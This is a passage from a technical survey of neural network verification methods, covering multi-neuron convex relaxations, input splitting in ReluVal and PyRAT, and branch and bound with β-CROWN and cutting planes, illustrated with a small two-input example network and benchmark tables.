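| Ordinary, 0.03 | 2.05% | 75.85% | 65.70% | 48.67% | 20.43% |
| Attack-trained, 0.1 | 3.33% | 71.34% | 61.59% | 34.37% | 16.25% |
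| Bound-trained, 0.1 | 4.09% | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% | 14.45% |

For the attack-trained network, the best relaxation certified only about ten percentage points more images than the fast method. MILP certified another 27 points, even though it ran out of time on some images. Tighter linear bounds would therefore have closed only a small part of the gap between the fast method and MILP. The limit on relaxations hardly mattered for the bound-trained network, because training had kept the relaxation's bounds close to the true ones.

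Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest change to which each network was provably robust, using ten images per data set. On MNIST networks with ordinary or attack-based training, this certified limit was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. Part of this gap may exist because the attack does not always find the smallest harmful change.

### Relaxing neurons together

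There are two ways past the barrier. One still treats each neuron separately but relates its output to all of its inputs, instead of only to their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a relaxation of this kind, and a fast propagation algorithm based on it beat the best possible bound from triangles. The example network shows why this can work. Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1,

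ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2.

The right-hand sides add up to 2, so y ≤ 2. Neither inequality follows from the triangles, which relate h1 only to x1 + x2 and h2 only to x1 − x2.

The other way is to relax several neurons jointly. The k-ReLU method of 2019 takes groups of up to k unstable neurons from one layer and computes the smallest convex region that contains all their possible inputs and outputs. Doing this for a whole layer would take exponential time, and even small groups are costly. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, made the computation faster by replacing the exact region with a slightly larger one. Their verifier works as follows:

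1. Choose overlapping groups of neurons from a layer, typically three to five in each.
2. For each group, bound the weighted inputs and their sums and differences. This gives up to 3^k − 1 constraints for k neurons.
3. Split the resulting region according to the neurons' phases. In each part, every ReLU is linear.
4. Compute a convex region that contains all the parts, and add its constraints to a linear program for the whole network.

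For the two neurons in the example, step 2 limits z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2 to between −2 and 2, which cuts the box down to the diamond. Step 3 divides the diamond into four triangles, and h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 holds in each. Because this inequality is linear, it also holds in the smallest convex region around all four parts. It is the same as the cutting plane h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 from the MILP encoding, and it proves y ≤ 2.

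Müller and colleagues verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. They also verified a steering network with over 100,000 neurons in a few minutes.

Adding neurons to a group does not always tighten the bound. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) consider the function max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. k-ReLU also gives 1.5, because the network has only one unstable neuron and there is nothing to group. A relaxation that also relates the ReLU's output to x2 gives the constraint ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which yields the exact bound of 1.

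No single-neuron relaxation can bound this maximum exactly, however a network computes it. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that the difficulty is less severe for functions of one input, where any convex piecewise linear function can be computed by some network that the triangle relaxation or DeepPoly analyses exactly. Interval analysis cannot do this for every such function. Multi-neuron relaxations can also handle the non-convex piecewise linear functions of one input.

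### Joint relaxations have a limit too

Mao and colleagues proved that even a relaxation covering every neuron in a layer is incomplete. Their example is a network whose first hidden layer maps a square of inputs to a set of points (u1, u2) that includes (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The true minimum of this output is 1, but any convex relaxation containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the output is 0. The later layers cannot remove that point, because the verifier relaxes each layer separately. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the error arbitrarily large.

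Relaxing several layers together does not avoid the problem in general. If a relaxation covers any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, Mao and colleagues can separate the two parts of the network again by inserting enough layers that copy their inputs. They conclude that a complete verifier needs something besides a convex relaxation, such as splitting. A joint relaxation can reduce the splitting required. The tightest joint relaxation of a layer never needs more parts in the worst case than a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer.

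### Choosing which neurons to relax jointly

Joint constraints take time to compute, and many of them may not affect the answer. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore compute them for only two or three neurons at a time, all from the same layer. They choose the neurons with a score that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split, since it identifies neurons whose relaxation makes the bounds too loose. In their worked example, DeepPoly gives an output a lower bound of −0.15, which is too low to prove that the output is never negative. Eight joint constraints on two neurons raise the bound to 0.1.

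They tested the method in Marabou on 344 local robustness queries for six MNIST networks, the largest with 800 hidden neurons. The versions they compared differed only in the first round of bound computation, after which Marabou ran its usual search with DeepPoly for up to 235 minutes per query. The experiment therefore measures the extent to which better initial bounds help a solver finish, not how many properties the relaxation can prove by itself.

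| Network | Queries | Solved with DeepPoly | Solved with a few joint neurons | Solved with nearly all neurons in joint groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
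| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

A leaky ReLU has a small positive slope for negative inputs, where an ordinary ReLU has slope 0. The partial method solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, but 65 of these came from a single network. It was slower on many easy queries, where the extra bounds were unnecessary. Relaxing nearly all neurons jointly usually took too long, but on the bilinear and softmax network it solved all 36 queries, taking an average of 6,485 seconds each. The partial method solved 29 of them, averaging 54 seconds each.

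The version with nearly all neurons is Shmuel and Katz's own, and generates constraints in the same way as their partial method. They did not compare either version with PRIMA or k-ReLU, so the results do not show that partial relaxation is better than the established joint methods.

### Fast analysis or exact solving?

The main argument for incomplete analysis is that it scales to large networks. Back-substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, and Chiu and colleagues report that bound propagation handles networks with millions of neurons. Bound propagation also works for sigmoid and tanh neurons, which have no finite set of phases to enumerate. A property proved with loose bounds is as certain as one proved by an exact solver.

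Developers can also train a network to suit the analysis. Salman and colleagues cite work showing that networks trained with intervals, the loosest shape, achieved some of the best certified results at the time. They acknowledge that the barrier is not necessarily a problem for someone who can choose the training method.

The case for exact solving is much stronger when someone else has already trained the network, as Salman and colleagues' results for the attack-trained network illustrate. An incomplete analysis also gives little information when it fails, because an "unknown" result can come from either an unsafe network or loose bounds.

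Most current verifiers run a fast analysis first and search only if it fails. Ladner and colleagues report results for SuperSimple, a 2026 competition entrant that omits the search. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the query. On the main set of benchmarks, it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. The lack of search does not explain the whole difference in proofs, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and on fewer benchmarks.

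## Splitting the input region into smaller boxes

A fast analysis that returns "unknown" on a large set of inputs can often succeed on a smaller one, because the approximation errors shrink along with the set. Input splitting uses this to turn an incomplete analysis into a search:

1. Compute bounds on the outputs over the current box of inputs.
2. If the bounds satisfy the property, accept the box.
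3. Otherwise, run the network on a point in the box, such as its centre. If the output violates the property, return that point as a counterexample.
4. If it does not, cut the box in two along one input and repeat the steps on each half.

The boxes together cover the whole input set, so the property holds once the verifier has accepted every box. Unlike NeVer's loop, this one needs no solver, and processors can check the boxes in parallel.

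### Slicing the example network

Plain interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 4 on the full square. Suppose the verifier cuts x2 into slices of width w and leaves x1 between −1 and 1. On the slice from a to a + w, z1 is at most 1 + a + w and z2 is at most 1 − a. These limits sum to 2 + w for every a.

| Slices of x2 | Width of each slice | Bound on y | Proves y ≤ 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | no |
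| 2 | 1 | 3 | no |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | yes |

The loop analyses seven boxes in all: the square, its two halves and the four quarters.

Cutting x1 instead would not lower the bound of 4, because each weighted input can still reach 2 in the slice that contains x1 = 1, however thin that slice is.

### When the bounds converge

The bounds approach the true output range if the computed output interval shrinks in proportion to the box. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, express this as a Lipschitz condition, which requires a constant L such that any box whose widest side is w gives an output interval no wider than L·w. Interval arithmetic meets this condition for any finite network of ReLU or sigmoid neurons because each layer multiplies the widths by at most a fixed factor.

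If the verifier cuts every side into N equal parts, each small box gives an output interval that is at most L·w/N wide and contains at least one actual output. The overall upper bound therefore exceeds the true maximum by at most L·w/N. The lower bound falls below the true minimum by at most the same amount, so the total error is at most 2·L·w/N.

Wang and colleagues expect faster convergence for networks whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly. However, L measures the sensitivity of the interval calculation, which can be much higher than that of the network itself. In the example, L is 4, although the network's output never changes by more than twice the largest change in an input.

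Unlike NeVer, input splitting is certain to find a clear violation as long as the verifier keeps cutting every input. The boxes around the violation shrink until the centre of one of them is a violation too. Like NeVer, input splitting proves any property that holds with some margin but may run forever if the true maximum equals the threshold. For the example network, no number of slices proves y ≤ 2, because the bound is always 2 + w. The triangle relaxation does not help, because neuron 2 is unstable in any box that has (1, 1) as its top right corner.

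Convergence can require many boxes, because a grid with N parts per side has N^d boxes for d inputs. (The formula in Wang and colleagues' proof includes only the N boxes on the grid's diagonal.) A verifier can often avoid the full grid, as in the example, where it had to cut only one of the two inputs. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs that need cutting. Suppose a network consists of ten copies of the example network, each with its own two inputs, and the property is that their average output is at most 2.5. With plain intervals, each of the ten x2 inputs needs four slices, which makes 4^10, or about a million boxes. For an image of 784 pixels, cutting each pixel's range once would give 2^784 boxes, about 10^236.

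### ReluVal

Wang and colleagues built their verifier, ReluVal, around this loop and added three techniques to reduce the number of boxes.

The first is symbolic intervals, which store each neuron's lower and upper bounds as linear formulas in the inputs. If a neuron is active throughout the box, ReluVal passes the formulas on unchanged. If it is unstable, ReluVal replaces the lower formula with 0 and usually replaces the upper one with its largest value, so the upper bound no longer depends on the inputs. On the example's full square, both neurons are unstable and the bound is still 4. On the smaller box with x1 from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.25 to 0.25, both are active throughout. Plain intervals give y ≤ 2.5 there, while the symbolic formula is y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. Symbolic intervals therefore become more useful as cutting makes more neurons stable.

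ReluVal also uses gradients to choose which input to cut. It works backwards from the output to compute an interval for the output's rate of change with respect to each input, treating the slope of an unstable ReLU as anything from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each input's largest possible rate by the width of that input's range and cuts the input with the highest product. In the example, the rate for x1 lies between 0 and 2 and the rate for x2 between −1 and 1. Both inputs have ranges of width 2, so the products are 4 and 2, and ReluVal cuts x1.

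That would be the wrong choice for plain intervals, but ReluVal's third technique makes the cut unnecessary. If the rate for an input never changes sign, the output is monotonic in that input and reaches its extreme values at the ends of the input's range. Since y never falls as x1 rises, it reaches its maximum on the edge x1 = 1. On that edge, z1 = 1 + x2 and z2 = 1 − x2, and neither is negative. The symbolic formula is then y = 2, which proves the exact bound.

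Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex on the ten ACAS Xu rules.

| Rule | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | over 123 hours | 4.1 hours | over 30× |
| φ2 | 34 | 34.3 hours | 32.6 hours | 1× |
| φ3 | 42 | 9.7 hours | 5.3 hours | 2× |
| φ4 | 42 | 3.9 hours | 7 minutes | 32× |
| φ5 | 1 | 6.4 hours | 4 minutes | 107× |
| φ6 | 1 | 61.2 hours | 47 seconds | 4,729× |
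| φ7 | 1 | over 24 hours | 2.6 hours | over 9× |
| φ8 | 1 | 12.0 hours | 40 seconds | 1,069× |
| φ9 | 1 | 32.3 hours | 4.3 hours | 7× |
| φ10 | 1 | 6.6 hours | 11 seconds | 2,165× |

ReluVal settled φ7 and finished φ1, two rules on which Reluplex had timed out. Wang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 200 times across the ten original rules and five new ones, but the speed-up varied widely. On the original ten, the median was about 30 times, and the total time fell by a factor of only about six, from at least 314 hours to 49. ReluVal also ran in parallel on several processor cores, which is hard to do with Reluplex, so some of the gain may come from using more hardware.

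The φ2 row leaves out two networks for which Reluplex reported false counterexamples because of rounding errors. ReluVal guards against such errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

Symbolic intervals contributed most to ReluVal's speed. Compared with plain intervals, they reduced the average depth of the tree of cuts by up to 49% and the running time by 99.99%. Using gradients to choose which input to cut reduced the depth by only 11% but the time by up to 96%. A small reduction in depth can save a lot of time because each additional level can double the number of boxes. The monotonicity check reduced the running time by about 17%.

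Input splitting can also map where a network fails. For one rule, Wang and colleagues varied only the distance to the intruder, from 400 to 10,000 feet, and had ReluVal keep splitting after it found a counterexample. It proved the network safe up to about 6,402 feet and found counterexamples throughout the rest of the range.

### Better cuts

The best input to cut depends on how the verifier computes its bounds. With zonotopes instead of intervals, cutting x1 does help on the example network. The half with x1 ≤ 0 has an upper bound on y of 1.33, and cutting the other half at 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. Three boxes are therefore enough to prove y ≤ 2.5, while cutting x2 would take four.

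*ReCIPH* (2022) uses the bounds themselves to choose which input to split. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) describe the version in their verifier, PyRAT. It scores each input by multiplying the width of its range by its coefficient in the linear expression the analysis has already computed for the output. In the example's zonotope, x2 cancels out of the expression for y, so its score is 0 and PyRAT would cut x1. On ACAS Xu and other networks, *ReCIPH* reports up to one to two orders of magnitude fewer boxes, and better results than gradient-based choices.

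Tighter bounds also reduce the number of boxes, but each box then takes longer to analyse. Lemesle and colleagues compared zonotopes with constrained zonotopes, which have additional inequalities much like those of a star set. Their test network had seven inputs and detected mooring-line failures on offshore platforms. For the hardest of four properties, PyRAT needed 10,113 analyses with zonotopes and 2,967 with constrained zonotopes. Zonotopes were still faster over the four properties, taking 95 seconds against 140, because each analysis took about a fifth of the time. On ACAS Xu, constrained zonotopes were faster and proved five more properties.

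*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) improves on ReluVal by keeping linear bounds for unstable neurons instead of replacing them with constants. The resulting tool, Neurify, was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal.

A verifier can sometimes discard part of a box without splitting it, much as Ehlers's use of the negated property rules out x1 ≤ 0.5 in the example network. In 2025, α,β-CROWN added such a method, called Clip-and-Verify. Its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it reduced problem size and running time by over 50% on neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system is stable.

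Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, cut the input region along arbitrary hyperplanes, not just parallel to the sides of the box. They choose the hyperplanes so that more neurons become linear in each part. In the example, a cut along the diagonal x1 + x2 = 0 fixes the phase of neuron 1 on both sides, which no single cut parallel to an axis can do.

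### Searching a grid of points, layer by layer

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) presents DLV, a tool that searches a finite set of points instead of computing bounds over boxes. DLV starts from an image and applies "manipulations", each of which raises or lowers some values by a fixed step. It follows every sequence of manipulations until the sequence leaves the chosen region, and checks the network's label at each point. If the label never changes, DLV reports that the image is safe with respect to those manipulations.

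This result covers the whole region only if the manipulations are minimal, meaning that none skips over a point whose label differs from the labels at both ends. Otherwise a narrow spike, like the one three ReLU neurons can build, could lie between two tested points. Pixels usually have only 256 possible values, so manipulations of one brightness level would skip nothing, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such a search is impractical.

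DLV therefore refines its steps as it moves deeper into the network. For each layer, it uses the SMT solver Z3 to find a region that covers the previous layer's region, and steps small enough to reproduce each of the previous layer's steps. Safety in the deeper layer then implies safety in the shallower one. If DLV finds hidden-layer values that change the label, it still has to search for an input that produces them, and there may not be one.

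A network with two inputs shows why the assumption matters. Huang and colleagues trained it to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. They then searched around one point with steps of 1 in each direction. All nine points they checked had the same label, although the region contained points with the other label. DLV found the change in label only when it repeated the search with finer steps in the first hidden layer.

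On large networks, DLV searches only part of the space. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, Huang and colleagues limited the search to 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the second layer, or 0.6%. DLV found a counterexample for one street sign and reported another as safe, but only for changes to those values. Huang and colleagues also assumed that groups of values could be changed independently, and they allowed approximate refinement between layers because exact refinement led to steps too small to search. DLV's "safe" is therefore much weaker than an unsat answer from a sound verifier.

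Later work replaced the minimality assumption with a Lipschitz constant, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The constant limits how fast the network's scores can change, so if the correct label's score is far enough above the others at one point, the label stays the same everywhere within a certain distance. The regions around the grid points then overlap and leave no gaps.

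### Few inputs or many

Lemesle and colleagues compared input splitting with splitting on ReLU phases in PyRAT, using constrained zonotopes for both and time limits of 60 to 116 seconds per property.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Properties | Proved without splitting | Proved by splitting inputs | Proved by splitting ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN (approximated controllers) | 4 | 60 | 10 | 58 | 19 |
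| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 42 | 138 | 83 |
| CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs) | 3,072 | 100 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

Input splitting also found counterexamples to the other two LinearizeNN properties and to 47 of the ACAS Xu ones, leaving one property undecided. These networks have only four or five inputs but can have hundreds of unstable neurons, up to 500 in LinearizeNN. Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge that PyRAT's ReLU splitting has shortcomings, so a verifier with a better version might narrow the gap between ReLU splitting and input splitting.

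On the photographs, input splitting proved only what a single analysis had already proved. If all 3,072 inputs contributed equally to the looseness of the bounds, halving the range of one would reduce that looseness by less than 0.02%. Fixing a neuron's phase constrains a combination of many inputs, which explains why it works better on images.

Wang and colleagues had some success with ReluVal on a digit classifier with 784 inputs, but only for tiny changes to the images. Of 1,000 images, it proved 956 robust to changes of up to 1 per pixel, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and 721 to changes of up to 2. The share proved robust fell quickly towards zero as the limit rose to 5.

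Many practical networks have few inputs, especially those that control machines. Among the 2026 competition's benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues list two to six inputs for the networks in cersyve, which covers safety certificates for control systems, and six for a benchmark on the stability of neural controllers. The VGG16 benchmark has about 150,000 inputs. PyRAT, which finished third, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. CORA, which finished sixth, splits both at the same time and repeatedly shrinks the input set around the inputs that might still be unsafe.

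## Branch and bound over ReLU phases

Branch and bound splits a query into cases, bounds each case, and splits again wherever the bound is inconclusive. Cutting the input set into boxes is one form of it, and *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* shows that solvers built around ReLU phases are another. The paper first rewrites every query as a minimisation by adding a layer whose single output is positive when the property holds and negative when it fails. For the example network and the property y ≤ 2.5, the added output would be 2.5 − y. A verifier can drop a case once it has a lower bound above 0 for this output, and can stop the whole search if running the network on some input gives a negative value.

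Verifiers then differ in how they split a case, how they bound it, and which case they take next.

| Verifier | Splits on | Bounds a case with | Order of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | the phase of a ReLU it has repaired too often | simplex, with separate limits on each ReLU's output | no priority |
| Planet | a phase chosen by the SAT solver | a linear program with triangle relaxations | no priority |
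| MILP solver | a binary variable | a linear program with fractional variables, plus cutting planes | the solver's own rules |
| ReluVal | the input with the largest estimated effect | symbolic intervals | many boxes in parallel |

Reluplex's repairs correspond to testing inputs in the other methods. They may hit on a counterexample, but nothing follows if they don't.

This view makes the parts interchangeable, and the paper recombines them in a new verifier called BaBSB. BaBSB takes the case with the worst bound first and splits the input that a quick estimate ranks best. It then bounds each half with a linear program, using triangle relaxations recomputed for that half. On 188 ACAS Xu properties, Reluplex settled 79% within two hours each, while BaBSB settled 98% within one hour and reached Reluplex's total about 100 times sooner.

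Variants of BaBSB show where the gain came from. Splitting the longest side of the box instead of using the estimate led to about ten times as many cases. Splitting on phases instead of inputs made little difference on these five-input networks. Recomputing the relaxation made a large difference. A variant that split on phases and used the same triangles as Planet, but recomputed them for every case, did far better than Planet. It spent about 1.7 seconds on each case, more than 1,000 times as long as Planet, but needed many fewer cases. The same variant was much slower than the other solvers on a shallow network for predicting vehicle collisions, where the relaxation was less loose to begin with.

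### Why phases suit images

Phase splitting's advantage on images, seen in PyRAT's results, comes partly from needing less computation. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out that rules for choosing an input to split either require too much computation or work poorly on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. BaBSB's rule computes bounds for both halves of every possible split before choosing one, which means 6,144 bounds per split for a colour photograph with 3,072 input values.

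Fixing a ReLU's phase constrains many inputs at once. It also replaces the neuron's triangle relaxation with an exact straight line, which removes that neuron's relaxation error.

Phase splitting can also prove properties that hold with no margin, while input splitting may run forever on them. The three-leaf case tree proves y ≤ 2 for the example network because the bound in each leaf is exactly 2.

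Neurify, the 2018 successor to ReluVal, was an early verifier that split ReLU phases instead of inputs. It splits the unstable neuron that most strongly influences the output, then gives the new constraint, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, to a linear-programming solver. Several other phase-splitting verifiers of the time also relied on such a solver, which took up most of their running time.

### β-CROWN: a price on breaking the split

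Bound propagation is much faster than linear programming, but on its own it cannot make full use of a phase constraint. CROWN and α-CROWN finish by evaluating a linear expression at the best corner of the input box, and that corner may violate the constraint.

Suppose neuron 2 of the example network is inactive, so x1 ≤ x2, and the verifier needs an upper bound on x1 − 0.5·x2. Over the whole box, the maximum is 1.5, at (1, −1), but this input violates x1 ≤ x2. Among inputs that satisfy the constraint, the maximum is 0.5, at (1, 1).

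Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this problem with a multiplier β ≥ 0, a standard device from optimisation. Every input in the case has x2 − x1 ≥ 0, so adding β·(x2 − x1) to the expression can only raise its value there. The largest value of the new expression over the whole box is therefore still a valid upper bound for the case:

x1 − 0.5·x2 + β·(x2 − x1) = (1 − β)·x1 + (β − 0.5)·x2.

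| β | New expression | Largest value on the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1 − 0.5·x2 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5·x1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5·x2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −x1 + 1.5·x2 | 2.5 |

Any β between 0.5 and 1 gives the exact answer. A β of 2 gives a useless bound, but not a wrong one.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards through the layers as before, adding one such term at each layer for every neuron it has split there. It tunes the multipliers β and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues use only 20 steps, and stopping early is safe because every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. They also prove that, for given limits on the hidden neurons, the best α and β give exactly the bound that a linear-programming solver would find.

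The β multipliers also make the method complete. In the example above, suppose all phases are fixed and the property is x1 − 0.5·x2 ≤ 1. Without β, the bound stays at 1.5 and no ReLUs are left to split, so an earlier verifier based on CROWN had to call a linear-programming solver at this point.

The same goes for cases that contain no inputs. If x1 is at least 0.5, the two neurons of the example network cannot both be inactive, because x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 imply x1 ≤ 0. With the same multiplier β on both constraints, the added terms sum to −2β·x1, which is at most −β. Raising β enough pushes the upper bound below any threshold, so the verifier drops the case. Twenty steps may not push it far enough, but then the verifier only wastes some time on further splits.

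### Thousands of cases at once

Graphics processors are poorly suited to solving linear programs because each of the many steps depends on the last. Bound propagation with multipliers performs the same matrix multiplications in every case. Only the fixed phases and the values of α and β differ, so the verifier can process many cases in one batch. Wang and colleagues bounded up to 4,096 cases at a time on one graphics card for small networks, and 8 at a time for a large residual network.

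They tested the method on 100 robustness queries for each CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per query. The table gives averages for two of the three networks. All four methods fit the branch-and-bound scheme, and BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which neuron to split.

| Bounding method and splitting rule | Base network: time (s) | Cases | Timeouts | Deep network: time (s) | Cases | Timeouts |
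|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 | 401 | 39% |
| CROWN without phase constraints | 695 | 119,523 | 17% | 106 | 2,455 | 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 | 205 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 | 41 | 0% |

On the base network, the linear-programming method processed roughly one case every two seconds, while β-CROWN with the same splitting rule processed more than 2,000 per second. The figures for earlier methods come from their developers, who used different hardware, but that difference cannot explain a gap this large.

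The effect of the multipliers is clearest on the deep network, where timeouts hardly distort the averages. Adding them reduced the number of cases from 2,455 to 205, though some of this reduction may come from β-CROWN optimising the limits on hidden neurons more thoroughly than the earlier method did.

Which refinements are worthwhile depends on how long each case takes. *A Unified View* found that recomputing every neuron's limits for each case helped greatly when a case took a second or more. For most of their networks, Wang and colleagues found it better to compute these limits once at the start, update only those of the neurons they split, and use the time saved to explore more cases.

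Branch-and-bound verifiers also got strong results when they stopped the search early and kept whatever it had proved. The single-neuron barrier still applies within each case, but splitting into cases gets around it. For one small convolutional MNIST network, the joint relaxations of PRIMA proved 59.8% of images robust, taking 42 seconds per image. β-CROWN proved 72.7% in 7 seconds per image, and attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 73.2%. On another network, a verifier based on semidefinite programming, whose relaxations are tight but very slow to compute, proved 43.4% and needed over 20 hours per image. β-CROWN proved 70.5% in 21 seconds per image.

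### Which neuron to split

A poor choice of neuron doubles the number of cases for almost no gain. BaBSR, the rule that Bunel and Lu's group developed, makes a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound and takes the neuron with the highest estimate. Much of the possible gain comes from the constant term in a neuron's upper line, −l·u/(u − l), which disappears once the phase is known. Consider a variant of the example network,

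y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.1·ReLU(x1 − x2).

Both constant terms are 1, but they enter the bound on y with weights 1 and 0.1. The verifier should therefore split neuron 1 first.

Such an estimate ignores many of the ways one neuron affects others. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses it only to shortlist neurons, then runs bound propagation on both phases of each candidate and picks the one with the largest actual improvement. In the table, replacing BaBSR with FSB halved both the average time and the timeouts on the base network. On the deep network, it cut the number of cases by a factor of five but the time by only 7%, since those queries took only a few seconds anyway.

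Neither rule covers neurons without phases. GenBaB extends branch and bound to other activation functions by splitting the range of a neuron's weighted input. Ladner and colleagues list it among the components of α,β-CROWN in 2026. For a sigmoid, the split resembles the partition that NeVer used in 2010, but GenBaB refines one neuron at a time, and only where it estimates that a split will help. To score a split, it expresses a bound on the network's output directly in terms of that neuron, then substitutes the limits that would apply after the split. As Shmuel and Katz explain, this estimates the new bound without another full pass through the network. Wang and colleagues caution that completeness is hard to guarantee for such functions, because no finite number of splits makes a sigmoid linear.

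### Cutting planes

A phase constraint involves only one neuron. A cutting plane can link several, and GCP-CROWN, the 2022 method that takes its cutting planes from a MILP solver, brings them into bound propagation in the same way as β-CROWN does with phases. The MILP section gave one for the example network: h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1. With a multiplier γ between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

y ≤ (1 − γ)·(h1 + h2) + γ·(x1 + 1) ≤ (1 − γ)·(x1 + 2) + γ·(x1 + 1) = x1 + 2 − γ.

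This is at most 3 − γ, so γ = 0.5 is enough to prove y ≤ 2.5 without any split, and γ = 1 gives the exact maximum of 2.

On its harder benchmark, GCP-CROWN verified twice as many instances as the 2021 competition winner. That winner was an earlier version of α,β-CROWN without cutting planes, so the comparison is close to an ablation of the cutting planes.

A MILP solver may take too long to find useful cutting planes for a large network. BICCOS, the method that infers them from branch and bound, gets them from cases the verifier has already proved. Let a1 and a2 be the binary variables of the MILP encoding, equal to 1 when a neuron is active. Suppose the verifier has proved y ≤ 2.5 for the case with both neurons active. It can then exclude that case everywhere else by requiring

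a1 + a2 ≤ 1.

The constraint does not hold for every input, but any counterexample must satisfy it. In the encoding, each neuron's output is at most 2a, so

y ≤ 2·a1 + 2·a2 ≤ 2,

which settles the three remaining combinations of phases together.

Clause learning would record the same fact as "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is inactive". That clause takes effect only after the solver has fixed one of the two phases, whereas the cutting plane tightens the bound even while both neurons are undecided. Like long clauses, cutting planes that involve many phases exclude very little, so BICCOS tries to leave out phases that contributed little to the proof.

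### Clipping away what is already settled

A verifier that splits a problem into cases normally either settles a case completely or keeps analysing all of it, even if only one corner of the region is in doubt. Clip-and-Verify removes the part that existing constraints already settle. Kaulen and colleagues report that it shrinks boxes during input splitting, and it also works with phase splitting and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons.

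The case used for β-CROWN can show the idea. Suppose the property is x1 − 0.5·x2 ≤ 0.75, again with x1 ≤ x2. A counterexample would need x1 > 0.75 + 0.5·x2, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Since x2 is at least −1, x1 must be above 0.25.
2. Since x2 ≥ x1, x2 must also be above 0.25, which raises the lower limit on x1 to 0.875.
3. The limit on x2 rises to 0.875 too, and x1 would then have to exceed 1.1875.

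No such input exists in the box, so clipping alone settles this case. More often, clipping leaves a smaller box, which can fix the phases of more neurons and shrinks the triangle relaxations of those that remain unstable.

The saving of over 50% on neural Lyapunov functions may not carry over to images. Lyapunov networks usually have few inputs, so a single constraint can remove a large part of the input box, but one spread over thousands of pixels barely limits any one of them.

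### The order of the search

If a property is false, examining cases in a good order can lead the verifier to a counterexample early. If the property is true, the verifier has to prove every case, so the order makes no difference for a given set of splits. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two verifiers on 500 queries for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Oliva, which first examines the cases most likely to contain a violation, found 44 counterexamples and proved 284 properties. α,β-CROWN found 7 counterexamples but proved 364 properties.

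BMiner changes how many splits the verifier makes before it computes the next bound. Along any path down the tree of cases, the bounds usually improve with each split, until at some depth the verifier can prove the case. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound after every split. If the first provable case is at depth 20, that takes 21 bounds, counting the one before any split.

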